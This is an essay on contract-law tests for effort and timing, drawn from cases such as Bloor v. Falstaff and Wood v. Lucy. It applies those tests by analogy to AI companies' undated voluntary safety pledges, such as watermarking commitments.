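# Best-efforts clauses and implied reasonable time in contract law as tests for undated AI safety pledges

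## Promises without a date or a defined result

A best-efforts clause in a contract requires a party to try to achieve a result, but not to guarantee it. An implied reasonable time is the period that courts read into a contract when the parties set no deadline. Judges use these two doctrines to decide whether someone has broken a loosely worded promise. AI developers have made many loosely worded public promises about safety, and the contract tests are one possible way to tell when a developer has broken one.

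In the *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the Biden White House published in 2023, AI companies agreed to "develop robust mechanisms", such as watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from), so that people could tell when a picture or a recording came from an AI system. They set no date. They also limited the promise to systems introduced after they had developed the watermark, so a company that never finishes its watermark has no product that ought to carry one. If a signatory has nothing to show after one year, or after three, it is hard to say on what day it broke its promise, or by what conduct.

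No court or scholar seems to have applied these doctrines directly to AI safety pledges, so everything below about AI companies is reasoning by analogy from commercial law, not settled doctrine.

### What makes a promise a contract

American discussions of contract law usually start with the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that courts often cite although it is not a statute. Open Casebook's *Introduction* reprints its opening definitions. A promise is a showing of intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, made so that the other side can fairly understand it as a commitment. The promisor makes the promise, the promisee receives it, and anyone else who would gain from its performance is a beneficiary. A contract is a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, or whose performance the law treats as a duty. *The Definition of Contract* (2016),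 from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, observes that this last definition is circular because it amounts to saying that a contract is an agreement to which the law will hold the parties.

To decide which agreements those are, common lawyers (those trained in the English and American tradition) look mainly for an offer, an acceptance, and consideration, which is something of value that each party gives. EBSCO's *Elements of a Contract* adds that the parties must understand the terms, consent freely, and be of sound mind and legal age. If a builder offers to put a new roof on a house for £12,000 and the owner accepts, the roof and the money are the consideration.

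If the builder is the owner's brother and offers the roof as a present, the owner gives nothing in return. Failure to deliver a promised gift is not an enforceable breach, according to Thomson Reuters' *the principles of contract law*. (There are ways round this. One is promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise enforceable without a bargain when someone reasonably relied on it.)

Thomson Reuters' *what is a contract* defines breach as a failure to perform a promise in the contract without a legal excuse. A finding of breach therefore requires a binding promise, nonperformance and no legal excuse. Nonperformance is the factual part, and means that the promisor did not do what it had promised when performance was due.

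### Binding and performed

Suppose the brother promised in front of the whole family that the roof would be on by Christmas, and on Boxing Day the rafters are still bare. The owner probably cannot sue him, but nobody in the family doubts that he failed to do what he promised. Whether the law would enforce a promise is a separate question from whether the promisor has performed it.

AI pledges are often hard to enforce, which makes it easy to overlook that they can still be kept or broken. When six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. That matters a great deal to anyone hoping for damages, but it doesn't affect whether, a year later, a signatory has done what it promised.

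Most of what follows is about what would count as failing to perform a pledge if it were a contract. The report discusses later whether anyone could enforce such a pledge.

### A result or an effort

A builder who promises to finish a roof has promised a result, so a missing roof is enough to show that he broke his promise. An estate agent who promises to try to sell a house has promised only effort. A house still unsold after six months does not by itself show that she broke her promise, so the owner has to find out whether she advertised it, arranged viewings and returned calls.

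French lawyers call a duty to achieve a result an *obligation de résultat* and a duty to make an effort an *obligation de moyens* (an obligation of means). In *Content and Performance* (1992), Marcel Fontaine credits the distinction to the jurist Demogue. Fontaine, a civil lawyer, helped draft an international set of contract rules that adopted it. His examples are a carrier, who promises to deliver the goods in perfect condition at the agreed time and place, and a physician, who promises attention and competence but not a cure.

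The difference also determines who bears the burden of proof. If a party promised a result and did not deliver it, a court presumes fault, and that party must prove an excuse such as *force majeure*, an event beyond its control. If it promised only efforts, the other party must prove a lack of diligence. This would be hard for anyone trying to hold an AI company to a promise of effort, since the company holds most of the evidence of how hard it tried.

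Fontaine wrote in 1992 that the distinction was foreign to common lawyers and that even Germany, a civil-law country, had not adopted it. American and English courts mostly look at the wording of the particular efforts clause instead. The clearest short statement of the distinction is probably in the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, which Fontaine helped to draft. The Principles are model rules that normally govern a contract only if the parties or an arbitrator choose them. UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* gives them with their official comment.

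Under Article 5.1.4, a party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. The comment compares two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales within a year and makes 13,000, so it has failed to perform, however hard it worked. The other promises "to use our best efforts to expand the sales of the product" without naming a figure. It must provide the advertising, customer visits and service that a reasonable firm of its size and experience would provide in that market, but it could sell far fewer than 13,000 items and still have performed. Because the comparison is with a person "of the same kind", a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise owes more than a less sophisticated one, and a leading AI developer could hardly ask for the lower standard.

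The wording often settles whether a promise is for a result or only for effort, and a deadline does not by itself make it a promise of a result. A builder who writes that the work "will be completed before 31 December" has guaranteed the date, but one who undertakes "to try to complete the work before 31 December" has promised only to try.

Where the wording is unclear, Article 5.1.5 lists other factors to consider. An unusually high price suggests a guarantee. So does a low risk of failure, which is why a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June must deliver it. A high risk of failure suggests a duty only to make an effort, as when a space agency undertakes to put a satellite into orbit and 22% of past launches have failed. The promisee's ability to influence the outcome also points towards effort. A firm that agrees to teach a customer's engineers a new chemical process cannot guarantee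 that they will master it, because they may not pay attention.

A tribunal applying this list could read the watermarking pledge either way. The word "develop" suggests a duty to achieve a result. But if robust watermarking was an unsolved technical problem when the companies signed, the risk of failure suggests a duty of best efforts. The price factor doesn't help because nobody paid for the pledge. According to Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of cross-border commercial law, uncertainty about success at the time of signing is also a reason parties choose a best-efforts duty.

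One document can contain both promises of a defined result and promises of effort. In *Bloor v Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (US District Court, S.D.N.Y., 1978), the contract for the sale of a beer brand required the buyer to pay 50 cents on every barrel it sold and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. The signers of the White House accord also made both kinds of promise. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and said that they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. A company with no auditor on 1 January has broken its promise, but one whose committee has not met by 1 February may still have kept its promise, depending on what it did to arrange the meeting.

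### Terms that nobody wrote down

Parties to a contract are free to make their own deal, but most contracts leave things out. Much of contract law consists of default rules, which *Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) describes as specifying the parts that the parties leave blank. When a court fills a gap this way, lawyers call the addition an implied term.

*Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, Fontaine's 1993 draft commentary, gives several reasons for reading terms into a contract that the parties did not write. Some terms are so obvious that the parties felt they "went without saying". For example, a firm that rents out and installs a whole computer network owes the customer some basic instruction in how to run it, even if the contract doesn't mention this. Other terms come from the practices of a trade, such as when a broker earns a commission. Others come from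 good faith. If two companies are negotiating a partnership and one is working through a costly feasibility study, the other must promptly say so if it decides to end the negotiation.

English judges reason in much the same way. In 1836 a court read local farming custom into a lease, so the tenant got an allowance for seed and labour that the lease did not mention. For obvious cases, a later judge proposed that a missing term counts as part of the contract if both parties would have impatiently said "of course" to a nosy passer-by who suggested it.

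Some implied terms are default rules, which apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. Others are mandatory and apply whatever the parties agree. For example, a British employer and worker cannot agree on a wage below the legal minimum. Article 5.1.7 of the UNIDROIT Principles contains both kinds. If the parties name no price, the usual price in the trade applies by default. If they let one party set the price and that party picks a manifestly unreasonable one, a reasonable price replaces it, even if the contract provides otherwise.

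Reasonable time is a default rule, so an AI company that doesn't want a judge to set its deadline can publish its own. The Principles also have a default rule for ending a contract. If the parties fix no duration, either may end the contract, but only by giving notice a reasonable time in advance. By analogy, a company could withdraw from an open-ended pledge, but it would have to give reasonable advance notice rather than quietly let the pledge lapse.

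Scholars disagree about what justifies filling these gaps. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) cites Richard Craswell's 1989 argument that theories basing contract law on the morality of promising offer no guidance on how courts should fill gaps. If Craswell is right, the principle that companies should keep their word does not determine when the watermark is due. One school would have courts supply the term that most parties in that position would have agreed on. Another would have courts sometimes supply a term the parties dislike, so that they write their own next time. The choice could matter quite a lot for an undated pledge, because the company that drafted it was usually best placed to include a date. The reasonable-time rule looks more like an attempt to find what the parties would have accepted than a penalty for vagueness.

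### Conduct and delay

A court uses the efforts test to judge what the promisor did while performance was under way, and the time test to decide when delay becomes a failure to perform, or default.

An efforts clause is an express term in which one party promises to try, and the court has to work out how much effort the parties meant. A reasonable time is an implied term, used when the contract does not say when performance is due. Under the rule in Trans-Lex's *Time of performance*, if the contract fixes a date, performance is due on that date. If it fixes a period, performance is due at any time within the period, unless the circumstances leave the choice to the other party. In any other case, performance is due within a reasonable time after the parties conclude the contract, which can be very short. In one of Fontaine's examples, a builder has to stop digging and telephones another firm,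 which agrees to lend him special equipment but does not say when. With the site at a standstill, a reasonable time probably means almost at once.

The two tests measure different things. An agent who promises best efforts to sell a house, then puts up a sign and ignores every caller, has failed the efforts test within a fortnight, long before anyone could complain that the sale was taking too long. A builder who promised a roof without a date is judged on whether he has taken longer than such a roof reasonably takes, because he promised the roof rather than diligence.

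Promises with a long period for performance and no interim deadlines are harder on the promisee. A company that promises to deliver something within four years can deliver it on the last day. Until then, nobody can complain under the time test unless the company repudiates the promise, meaning it shows by its words or conduct that it will not perform at all. If the company had instead promised four years of effort, three idle years could already count as nonperformance under the efforts test.

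## Bloor v. Falstaff and the duty to weigh the other party's interest

An agent who ignores every caller has plainly made no effort. More often, courts see a promisor that made some effort, but only as much as suited its own business. They must then decide how much weight it should have given the other party's interests. The American cases on this question go back to 1917 and a contract that did not mention effort.

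### Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon

Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, was a fashion designer whose name helped sell dresses and parasols. In 1915 she gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsement on other people's goods and to market her own designs. The arrangement would last at least a year, and they would split the profits equally. According to Wood, she then endorsed fabrics, dresses and hats without his knowledge and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had never promised to do anything.

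In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), the court found for Wood by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo's opinion conceded that Wood had not promised reasonable efforts "in so many words", but read the promise into the contract. Lady Duff-Gordon could not market her designs through anyone else for a year, and her only pay was a share of whatever Wood brought in. "Unless he gave his efforts, she could never get anything," Cardozo wrote. The contract also recited that Wood had a business organisation suited to the work, and he had promised to account to her every month. These terms would have made no business sense if Wood had been free to do nothing.

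Lawyers still explain the rule in much the same way. *Role of Effort in Contract Performance* (DiMatteo, Infantino and colleagues, 2025) says that courts imply a duty of best efforts in exclusive agencies to align the interests of the agent and the principal (the person the agent acts for). The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that almost every US state has enacted, has a similar rule for exclusive dealing in goods. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the seller must use best efforts to supply the goods and the buyer must use best efforts to promote their sale. Cardozo had written only of "reasonable" efforts, and lawyers dispute whether "best" efforts require more.

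The implied duty helped Wood, even though he owed it, because without it he would have had no contract to sue on. Cardozo didn't say how much effort Wood owed because he didn't need to. Victor Goldberg (2007), in *Desperately Seeking Consideration*, doubts that Cardozo should have implied the duty at all. Wood had put a best-efforts clause in his contract with Rose O'Neill, the inventor of the Kewpie doll, who accused him of breaking it. He may therefore have chosen to leave one out of his contract with Lady Duff-Gordon. An undated AI pledge raises a similar doubt if the company has put dates on its other promises.

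### The sale of Ballantine

*Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* concerned an express efforts clause, and Salem (2018), in a comment on Delaware law, calls it the "oft-cited standard" for such clauses. P. Ballantine & Sons was an old brewery in Newark, New Jersey, that sold cheap beer in the north-eastern states and had lost money since 1965. Investors Funding Corporation, a property company with no brewing experience, bought it in 1969 for about $16 million. Investors Funding raised advertising to $1 million a year and sales grew, but it lost $15.5 million in 33 months. One of its executives testified that, the day after the chairman bought the brewery, he told him to sell it.

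Falstaff, then the fifth-largest brewer in the United States, bought the Ballantine brands and distribution system in March 1972, but not the brewery. It paid $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years. Clause 8 of the contract required it to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Under another clause, if Falstaff substantially discontinued the distribution of Ballantine beer, it would owe $1.1 million for each year left in the royalty period.

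For three years Falstaff carried on much as before, keeping the same advertising budget and delivering to small shops and bars in its own trucks. It claimed to have lost $22 million on the brand. By March 1975 it could not meet its payroll, and Paul Kalmanovitz, an entrepreneur with 40 years in brewing, put in money and took control.

To cut costs, Kalmanovitz reduced Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000, according to the appeal court. The trial judge gave $115,000 as the total since the start of 1976, which would make the cut deeper. Kalmanovitz described his sales policy as "You come and get it," and he closed four of the six depots that delivered to small accounts. One of the four, at North Bergen, New Jersey, served the New York area and was apparently losing about $2.2 million a year.

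Falstaff recovered and made $8.7 million in 1976, while Ballantine's sales fell from about 1.4 million barrels in 1974 to 974,774 in 1975, 582,964 in 1976 and 518,899 in 1977. Small brewers were losing ground to five national brands in those years, but much more slowly. Sales by brewers outside the top 15 fell 13% from 1974 to 1976, while Ballantine's fell 59% according to the barrel counts from the trial, although the appeal court put its fall at 46%.

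The seller was by then in bankruptcy proceedings, and its trustee, James Bloor, sued. Judge Brieant of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Falstaff had been in breach since September 1975. Much of his evidence came from New York City. Nobody at Falstaff had studied how closing the North Bergen depot would affect Ballantine, and Kalmanovitz had not consulted the regional manager. In September 1975 Ballantine sold no beer in the city. Falstaff then picked a distributor who owned a competing brand and reached at most 2,000 of the 15,000 or more accounts the depot had served.

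That same autumn Guinness-Harp, a beer importer, offered to supply Ballantine to about 13,000 of the city's 15,000 licensed retailers at the prices Falstaff was asking. Falstaff refused because it did not want to "invite competition" for its existing distributor. It also stopped setting goals for its salesmen, though goals cost nothing. The same beer went into both brands' cans, but the company earned about $4.20 more on a barrel of Falstaff than on a barrel of Ballantine, even before the royalty. Brieant thought this was why it cared so little about Ballantine.

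### What Falstaff owed

Falstaff appealed the Southern District of New York's judgment to the federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, where Judge Henry Friendly upheld it in 1979. Falstaff's lawyers complained that Brieant had required the company to keep up Ballantine's sales volume whatever the losses. They had some reason to think so, because he had quoted in a footnote the rule that financial hardship, even insolvency, does not excuse performance. Friendly did not think the decision rested on that footnote, and he set a milder standard under which Falstaff did not have to "spend itself into bankruptcy" for Ballantine, or even sell the beer at a substantial loss.

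Falstaff could also give reasonable consideration to its own interests. Judge Friendly took this principle from *Van Valkenburgh v. Hayden Publishing* (1972), a New York case about an author and a publisher. Under that case, a publisher may pursue its own interests even if the author's royalties suffer a little, but if the harm becomes obvious enough, the publisher has broken its promise to promote the book.

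Falstaff next argued that it had treated all its beers alike, and Friendly partly agreed. He rejected Brieant's inference that the company had favoured its own label in Texas and Missouri, because Texas was Falstaff territory and the low price there was a promotion for a bicentennial can. But he did not think equal treatment was enough. Falstaff could run its own brands for profit and let their volume fall. The Ballantine royalty, however, was an essential part of the purchase price, so letting Ballantine's volume fall also reduced what the seller received for the brand.

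Friendly, citing Cardozo's decision, added that even without clause 8 Falstaff would have owed a good-faith effort to make substantial sales. Clause 8 required more, and Friendly italicized the word "high" when quoting it. The clause ruled out Kalmanovitz's policy of putting profit first "without fair consideration of the effect on Ballantine volume".

Falstaff had some room to make cuts while it was close to insolvency. Once that danger had passed and sales were still dropping, it had "at least to explore" whether it could slow the decline without substantial losses. This is partly a duty to look for alternatives, and Falstaff could not easily claim there were none, because Guinness-Harp had brought it one.

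### Who has to prove what

In the civil-law scheme that Fontaine described, the promisee has to prove that the promisor was not diligent. Friendly also put the initial burden on the promisee, but he made it much easier to meet. Bloor had to show only that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume" and was content to let it plummet as long as that suited overall profit. He did not have to show which steps Falstaff should have taken. The burden then shifted to Falstaff to prove that it could have done nothing significant for Ballantine's sales without financial disaster.

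This suits a promisee who cannot observe the promisor's internal operations. By analogy, someone holding an AI company to a promise of effort would not have to identify the experiments its researchers should have run. Minutes in which executives cut a safety team's budget without mentioning the pledge might be enough to require the company to explain why it could not have done more.

The weakness of this duty is that a shrewder firm than Falstaff would have commissioned a study, ignored it and closed the depot anyway. Judge Friendly asked for *fair* consideration, so a sham study ought not to satisfy the duty, but the promisee would have to prove from outside the firm that the study was a sham.

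### How large a loss

Friendly did not settle how much money a promisor must be prepared to lose. He excluded steps that involve substantial losses when he described the duty to explore, but only steps that would have been financially disastrous, a far higher threshold, when he described what Falstaff had to prove. Falstaff argued for a threshold much lower than either, relying on *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons*, which New York's highest court had decided in 1975.

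In Goldberg's account of that case, Levy ran a wholesale bakery and toasted its stale and misshapen loaves into breadcrumbs. It had agreed to sell all the crumbs it produced to the Crushed Toast Company at six cents a pound, and either side could cancel on six months' notice. Levy found the crumbs unprofitable and asked for seven cents. When the buyer refused, Levy took the oven apart and sold the old loaves to makers of animal food.

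The court held that Levy had to keep making crumbs in good faith until it cancelled the contract, even at no profit. Levy could stop earlier only if its losses were "more than trivial", which was a question for trial. Falstaff argued that the same limit applied to best efforts, so that it never had to do anything for Ballantine that would cost more than a trivial sum.

Friendly never quite said how much loss a promise of best efforts can require. He said that Brieant had not demanded heavy losses, and remarked in a footnote that New York law was "far from clear". He probably did not need to settle the question, because some of what Falstaff had neglected to do would have cost it nothing. It would be odd if Levy and Falstaff had to bear the same loss, because their contracts differ. Levy owed only the good faith that the Uniform Commercial Code requires of someone who sells his whole output,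 and he could leave on six months' notice. Falstaff had expressly promised best efforts, and could leave only by paying $1.1 million a year. The most likely reading is that a promise of best efforts can require more than trivial losses, though nothing close to ruin.

Goldberg thinks the New York court got *Feld* wrong. Levy would have carried on at seven cents, so the dispute was over a penny a pound. Levy dismantled an oven that seems to have had no other use, which showed that six cents did not cover its running costs. The Crushed Toast Company had other suppliers and could store crumbs for a long time, so it needed little protection, and Goldberg doubts that it would have paid for any. He objects to the best-efforts standard on similar grounds. New York courts make a party lose some money, "just not too much money", and he sees no sign that the parties themselves would have chosen such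 a vague standard.

### Counting the lost barrels

To calculate damages, Brieant had to estimate how much Ballantine a diligent Falstaff would have sold. Bloor's expert offered six groups of beers for comparison, including all brewers outside the top 15. Brieant instead chose Rheingold and Schaefer, two cheap beers sold mainly in the north-east, which the experts on both sides had accepted as comparable. He assumed that with best efforts Ballantine's sales would have declined at the same rate as those two brands' combined sales, and he used 1974, the last full year before Kalmanovitz took control of Falstaff, as his base.

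| Period | Rheingold and Schaefer (% of 1974 sales) | Ballantine (% of 1974 sales) | Barrels lost | Royalties lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 1975 | 98.9 | 69.3 | 138,863 | $69,432 |
| 1976 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 637,511 | $318,755 |
| 1977 | 70.4 | 36.9 | 472,189 | $236,095 |
| January to March 1978 (projected) | 50 | 30 | 70,350 | $35,175 |

The royalties came to $659,456. Brieant deducted $29,194 because Kalmanovitz had stopped some illegal sales practices, such as bribing large customers, and a promise of best efforts does not oblige anyone to continue them. A small deduction for a trademark dispute brought the award to $628,528. Falstaff had also withheld or underpaid royalties on beer that it did sell, so the full judgment was about $1.3 million.

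Friendly admitted that the method might give Bloor too much, because Falstaff did not necessarily have to do everything that Rheingold and Schaefer did. Schaefer may have kept up its sales only by losing a great deal of money, which Friendly had just said Falstaff had no duty to do. He let the award stand because Falstaff had not raised the point clearly enough, and because the party that breaks a contract bears the uncertainty about how much the breach cost. So a court can use a looser comparison to set damages than to decide whether a breach occurred.

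Bloor also claimed the $1.1 million a year for substantial discontinuance. From September 1975 to the end of the royalty period, this would have totaled about $2.8 million, more than four times what he won for lack of effort. He argued that the 63% drop in sales from 1974 to 1977 and the closed depots amounted to discontinuance. Both courts rejected the claim. Brewers normally distribute through independent wholesalers, and Falstaff had raised the number of distributors carrying Ballantine from 106 to 644. Sales of half a million barrels a year were also still substantial.

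Much of the fall was not Falstaff's doing either. By Brieant's comparison, Ballantine would have lost about 30% of its 1974 volume by 1977 even with best efforts, so neglect explains only a little over half of the drop. He also thought the best-efforts clause would be redundant if a decline like this one triggered the discontinuance clause, and he reserved the $1.1 million payments for a nearly complete stop.

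### Effort that maximises the joint gain

Friendly's phrase "fair consideration" does not specify how much weight a manager should give the other party. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott proposed an exact answer in *Principles of Relational Contracts* (1981). They thought traditional doctrine did little to explain best efforts, and suggested that the promisor should choose the level of effort that produces the largest combined gain for the parties. Verkerke (2014) places a section on best efforts as "joint maximization" after *Bloor* in his contracts casebook.

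Suppose a promisor is deciding whether to take one more step, such as a new advertising campaign. Let ΔP be the change in its own profit after all its costs, including royalties, and let ΔR be the change in what the promisee receives. A promisor that looks only to itself takes the step if

ΔP > 0

A promisor that owes effort in Goetz and Scott's sense takes it if

ΔP + ΔR > 0

In an invented example, the campaign would leave the promisor $300,000 worse off after paying royalties and bring the promisee $400,000. ΔP is −$300,000, so a selfish promisor refuses. The sum is −$300,000 + $400,000 = $100,000, so a promisor bound by the joint test has to run the campaign. The $400,000 is a transfer between the parties, so the campaign makes $100,000 before royalties, and a single company that owned the brand outright would run it. If the promisee stood to gain only $200,000, the sum would be −$100,000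 and the promisor could refuse.

The economic argument for making one side lose $300,000 for the other's benefit, even if that seems unfair, is that the parties would have wanted this rule when they signed. It gives them more to divide, and a buyer that expects to bear such costs can offer less at the start. This argument fits a brewery sale better than a public pledge, which has no purchase price to adjust. The calculation also needs a figure for the promisee's gain. A royalty supplies one, but nobody has put a dollar value on what the public gains from an AI company's safety work.

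The formula gives sensible results on the facts of *Bloor*. The North Bergen depot was losing about $2.2 million a year, while Ballantine's lost royalties across all markets in 1976 came to $318,755. If closing the depot saved close to $2.2 million a year, the joint test allowed Falstaff to close it. The Guinness-Harp offer would have cost Falstaff nothing and raised the royalties, so the joint test required Falstaff to pursue it. Friendly reached a similar conclusion. He thought Falstaff could go back to selling through wholesalers but was at fault for not making them nearly as effective as its own trucks had been.

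But Friendly did not adopt the formula, and the campaign with invented figures shows how its results could differ from those under his opinion. Goetz and Scott would count a dollar to the promisee the same as a dollar to the promisor. Friendly required fair consideration, which need not mean equal weight, and he excused substantial losses even where the promisee would gain more than the promisor lost. A loss of $300,000 would probably not have counted as substantial for Falstaff in 1976, when its profit was $8.7 million, but it might have for a brewer that could barely meet its payroll. Under *Feld*, as Falstaff read it, any more than trivial loss would have excused either brewer.

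### Holding the parties to what they wrote

Goldberg's doubts about efforts duties extend to *Bloor*. *In Search of Best Efforts* (Goldberg, 2000) reinterprets the case, and Goldberg returned to it in his 2006 book *Framing Contract Law*. In a conference panel on the book, published as *Transactional Economics* (Gergen, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007), Keith Rowley summarized Goldberg's position on *Bloor* as being that courts should enforce what the parties wrote if it is clear, and turn to the surrounding circumstances only if it is not. Mark Gergen expected that Goldberg would strip most of the force from duties of good faith and best efforts, and would enforce agreed damages as written.

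He gives his reasons in his article on the Uniform Commercial Code. Commercial parties can protect themselves with minimum quantities, standby charges or agreed damages, each of which puts a price on what the other side may do.

One detail in the trial record gives Goldberg's argument considerable support. The seller had at first demanded a minimum royalty, the sort of device that Goldberg recommends. According to Brieant, the seller dropped the demand when Falstaff agreed to buy a debt of about $830,000 that a Pennsylvania distributor owed for beer. When the court later awarded royalties on barrels that Falstaff never sold, it could seem to restore some of the protection the seller had traded away.

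Unlike a minimum royalty, which would have stayed the same however badly small brewers did, the award shrank with the market. The seller therefore bore the risk that people would stop buying cheap regional beer, and Falstaff paid only for its own neglect. The seller could well have given up protection against a bad market while keeping the promise of effort.

The money terms also left a gap, because the payment for discontinuance was $1.1 million a year, equal to the royalty on 2.2million barrels, while Falstaff owed royalties of about $260,000 at its 1977 volume. If clause 8 had required little or nothing, Falstaff's cheapest course would have been to let the brand decline slowly and never formally drop it, which is close to what it did. Clause 8's promise of best efforts addressed this gap, and Friendly relied on its wording when he stressed "high". He also read "substantially discontinues"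 literally, refusing to stretch it in Bloor's favour.

The parties also seem unlikely to have fine-tuned this contract much. They negotiated it in a single session of more than 33 hours, without a break for meals, and Brieant found at least two serious errors in the wording. Goldberg's objection is strongest against an implied duty like the one in *Wood*, where the parties had written nothing about effort. Falstaff had promised best efforts in writing, so a court that gave those words no effect would also have been rewriting the contract.

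## Three views of what efforts clauses demand

Lawyers often negotiate at length over whether to promise "best" or "reasonable" efforts, but they disagree about whether the choice changes anything. Judge Friendly did not have to decide whether Falstaff, which promised "best" efforts, would have owed less under a promise of "reasonable" ones. On one view, every efforts clause demands reasonable conduct in the circumstances. Another view ranks the wordings, with "best" above "reasonable". Some New York judges take a stricter view and will not enforce a promise of effort, whatever its adjective, unless it comes with an objective measure of success.

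### One standard under many names

In *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions* (2019), Kenneth Adams, who teaches contract drafting, makes the fullest case for a single standard. The wordings he describes range from plain "best efforts" to "best good-faith reasonable efforts". He also treats verbs such as "endeavor", "seek" and "strive" as substitutes for an efforts clause, so the White House accord's "will aim to" would probably count as one too.

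He thinks it makes no sense to require more than reasonable effort, because what counts as trying hard already depends on who is trying. Suppose someone promises to do their best to run a distance faster than ever before. For a world-class athlete with sponsors, that might mean altitude training and hired coaches, while a middle-aged beginner with a job and a family owes a much lighter programme. Scarce resources lower the effort required, while urgency, high stakes and ample money raise it, so reasonable effort can be very demanding.

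Adams also doubts that anyone could define a standard stricter than reasonableness. A court would have to decide whether the promisor must spend a little more than a sensible firm would or everything it has, and the phrase "best efforts" doesn't specify which. He compares this problem to the grades of fault in accident law, where American courts have long used "gross negligence", "recklessness" and "wantonness" for conduct worse than carelessness without agreeing on how they differ.

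Adams's remaining argument is about English usage. In "best efforts", he says, "best" adds emphasis rather than meaning, like "full" in "at full capacity". The phrase comes from the old expression "to do one's endeavour", which people used with or without "best". In a collection of more than 560 million words of contemporary American English, Adams found 755 uses of "best efforts" and 44 of "reasonable efforts". None of 100 randomly chosen "best efforts" examples came from a legal setting, but 28 of the 44 "reasonable efforts" examples did. He infers that "best efforts" is the ordinary way to say that someone will try hard, and that lawyers came up with "reasonable efforts" because they feared a judge would take "best" literally.

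These counts are good evidence about ordinary speech but weaker evidence about contracts. If lawyers adopted the milder phrase to avoid a literal reading of the stronger one, some of them presumably meant something different by it.

Most American courts nevertheless reach the same result as Adams. He found only two opinions that rank best efforts above reasonable efforts. Charles Thau's 2021 note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?*, adds only a handful more, although he wants courts to change their approach.

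The Uniform Commercial Code seems to support Adams too. Its rule on exclusive dealing requires "best efforts", which the official comment explains as "reasonable diligence as well as good faith". But Thau notes that the comment also holds an exclusive agent to "reasonable effort and due diligence", and he infers that best efforts must be reasonable effort plus something else. It is hard to see, though, what diligence adds to an effort that was already reasonable.

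The leading Delaware case is *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017). In September 2015, the two pipeline companies agreed to merge for $6.05 billion in cash plus equity, according to Kramer Levin's *The Commercially Reasonable Efforts Standard as Defined by the Delaware Supreme Court*. The merger could close only if Energy Transfer's own tax lawyers gave an opinion that it should be tax-free. Energy Transfer promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. McCarter's *Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P., et al* recounts that Energy Transfer's tax lawyer decided, after speaking with the company, that he could no longer give the opinion. He also rejected two solutions that Williams's lawyers proposed, and Energy Transfer terminated the agreement.

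The Delaware Supreme Court held by four votes to one that both promises obliged the parties "to take all reasonable steps", according to the law firm Shearman. It found that the trial court had read the duty too narrowly, but Energy Transfer still won. Hughes Hubbard's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on ETE-Williams Case* (2017) explains that the majority did not think the company broke its promise merely by pointing out a possible tax problem to its lawyers. Chief Justice Strine dissented, stressing Energy Transfer's known wish to escape the deal. He also ranked "commercially reasonable" efforts slightly below "best" efforts. Adams notes that Strine relied on a passage from the 2001 edition of a treatise, which its authors had since changed.

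In *Menn v. ConMed* (2022), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered another label, "commercially best efforts", in a contract to buy a surgical-device business. The buyer had stopped developing the device because of safety concerns, and the sellers lost later payments that depended on it. The court saw little difference between the labels and found that the buyer had not broken its promise.

Delaware's single standard, "all reasonable steps," requires about as much as Thau claims best efforts does, so a promisor that bargained for a weaker adjective may have gained nothing.

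The best reply to Adams is that the parties' shared intent should govern. Under the Restatement, if both parties attach the same meaning to a term, that meaning controls. Adams gives an example in which guarantors promise "reasonable best efforts" to file a document and "commercially reasonable efforts" to have it take effect. He admits that nobody writes such a sentence by careless copying, yet he would have a court consider applying one standard to both promises, and even consider ignoring emails in which both sides agreed that "best" meant more. He argues that the agreed meaning is unworkable, so his position depends heavily on his claim that nobody can identify a standard above reasonableness.

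### A ladder with "best" at the top

Thau begins with a bright but lazy teenager whose mother will buy him a puppy if he tries to get straight As. He can promise either his "best efforts" or his "reasonable efforts". Most people, lawyers included, would probably tell him to choose "reasonable". Deal lawyers also assume that "best efforts" demands more, and many fight to remove it from a contract before their client signs. An American Bar Association committee lists the meanings that some deal lawyers give to five common wordings of efforts clauses.

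| Wording | What some deal lawyers take it to require |
|---|---|
| Best efforts | Essentially everything in the party's power |
| Reasonable best efforts | Somewhat less, but possibly still substantial effort |
| Reasonable efforts | Nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances |
| Commercially reasonable efforts | Nothing commercially harmful, such as large unexpected spending |
| Good faith efforts | Honesty and fair dealing, which the law requires anyway |

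The case for following this usage is that judges are supposed to enforce what the parties meant. They normally presume that different words in one document have different meanings, and they try not to treat any word as redundant. Thau thinks a single standard breaks these rules.

He also thinks a vague test of reasonableness encourages lawsuits, because parties tend to settle when they can predict the result, and under such a test each side can hope to win. Juries have trouble with the test too. In *Macksey v. Egan*, a Massachusetts case, the trial judge gave jurors instructions that seem hard to apply. The judge told them that best efforts meant what was reasonable in the circumstances, that this was equal to a good-faith effort, and that the defendants could give reasonable consideration to their own interests.

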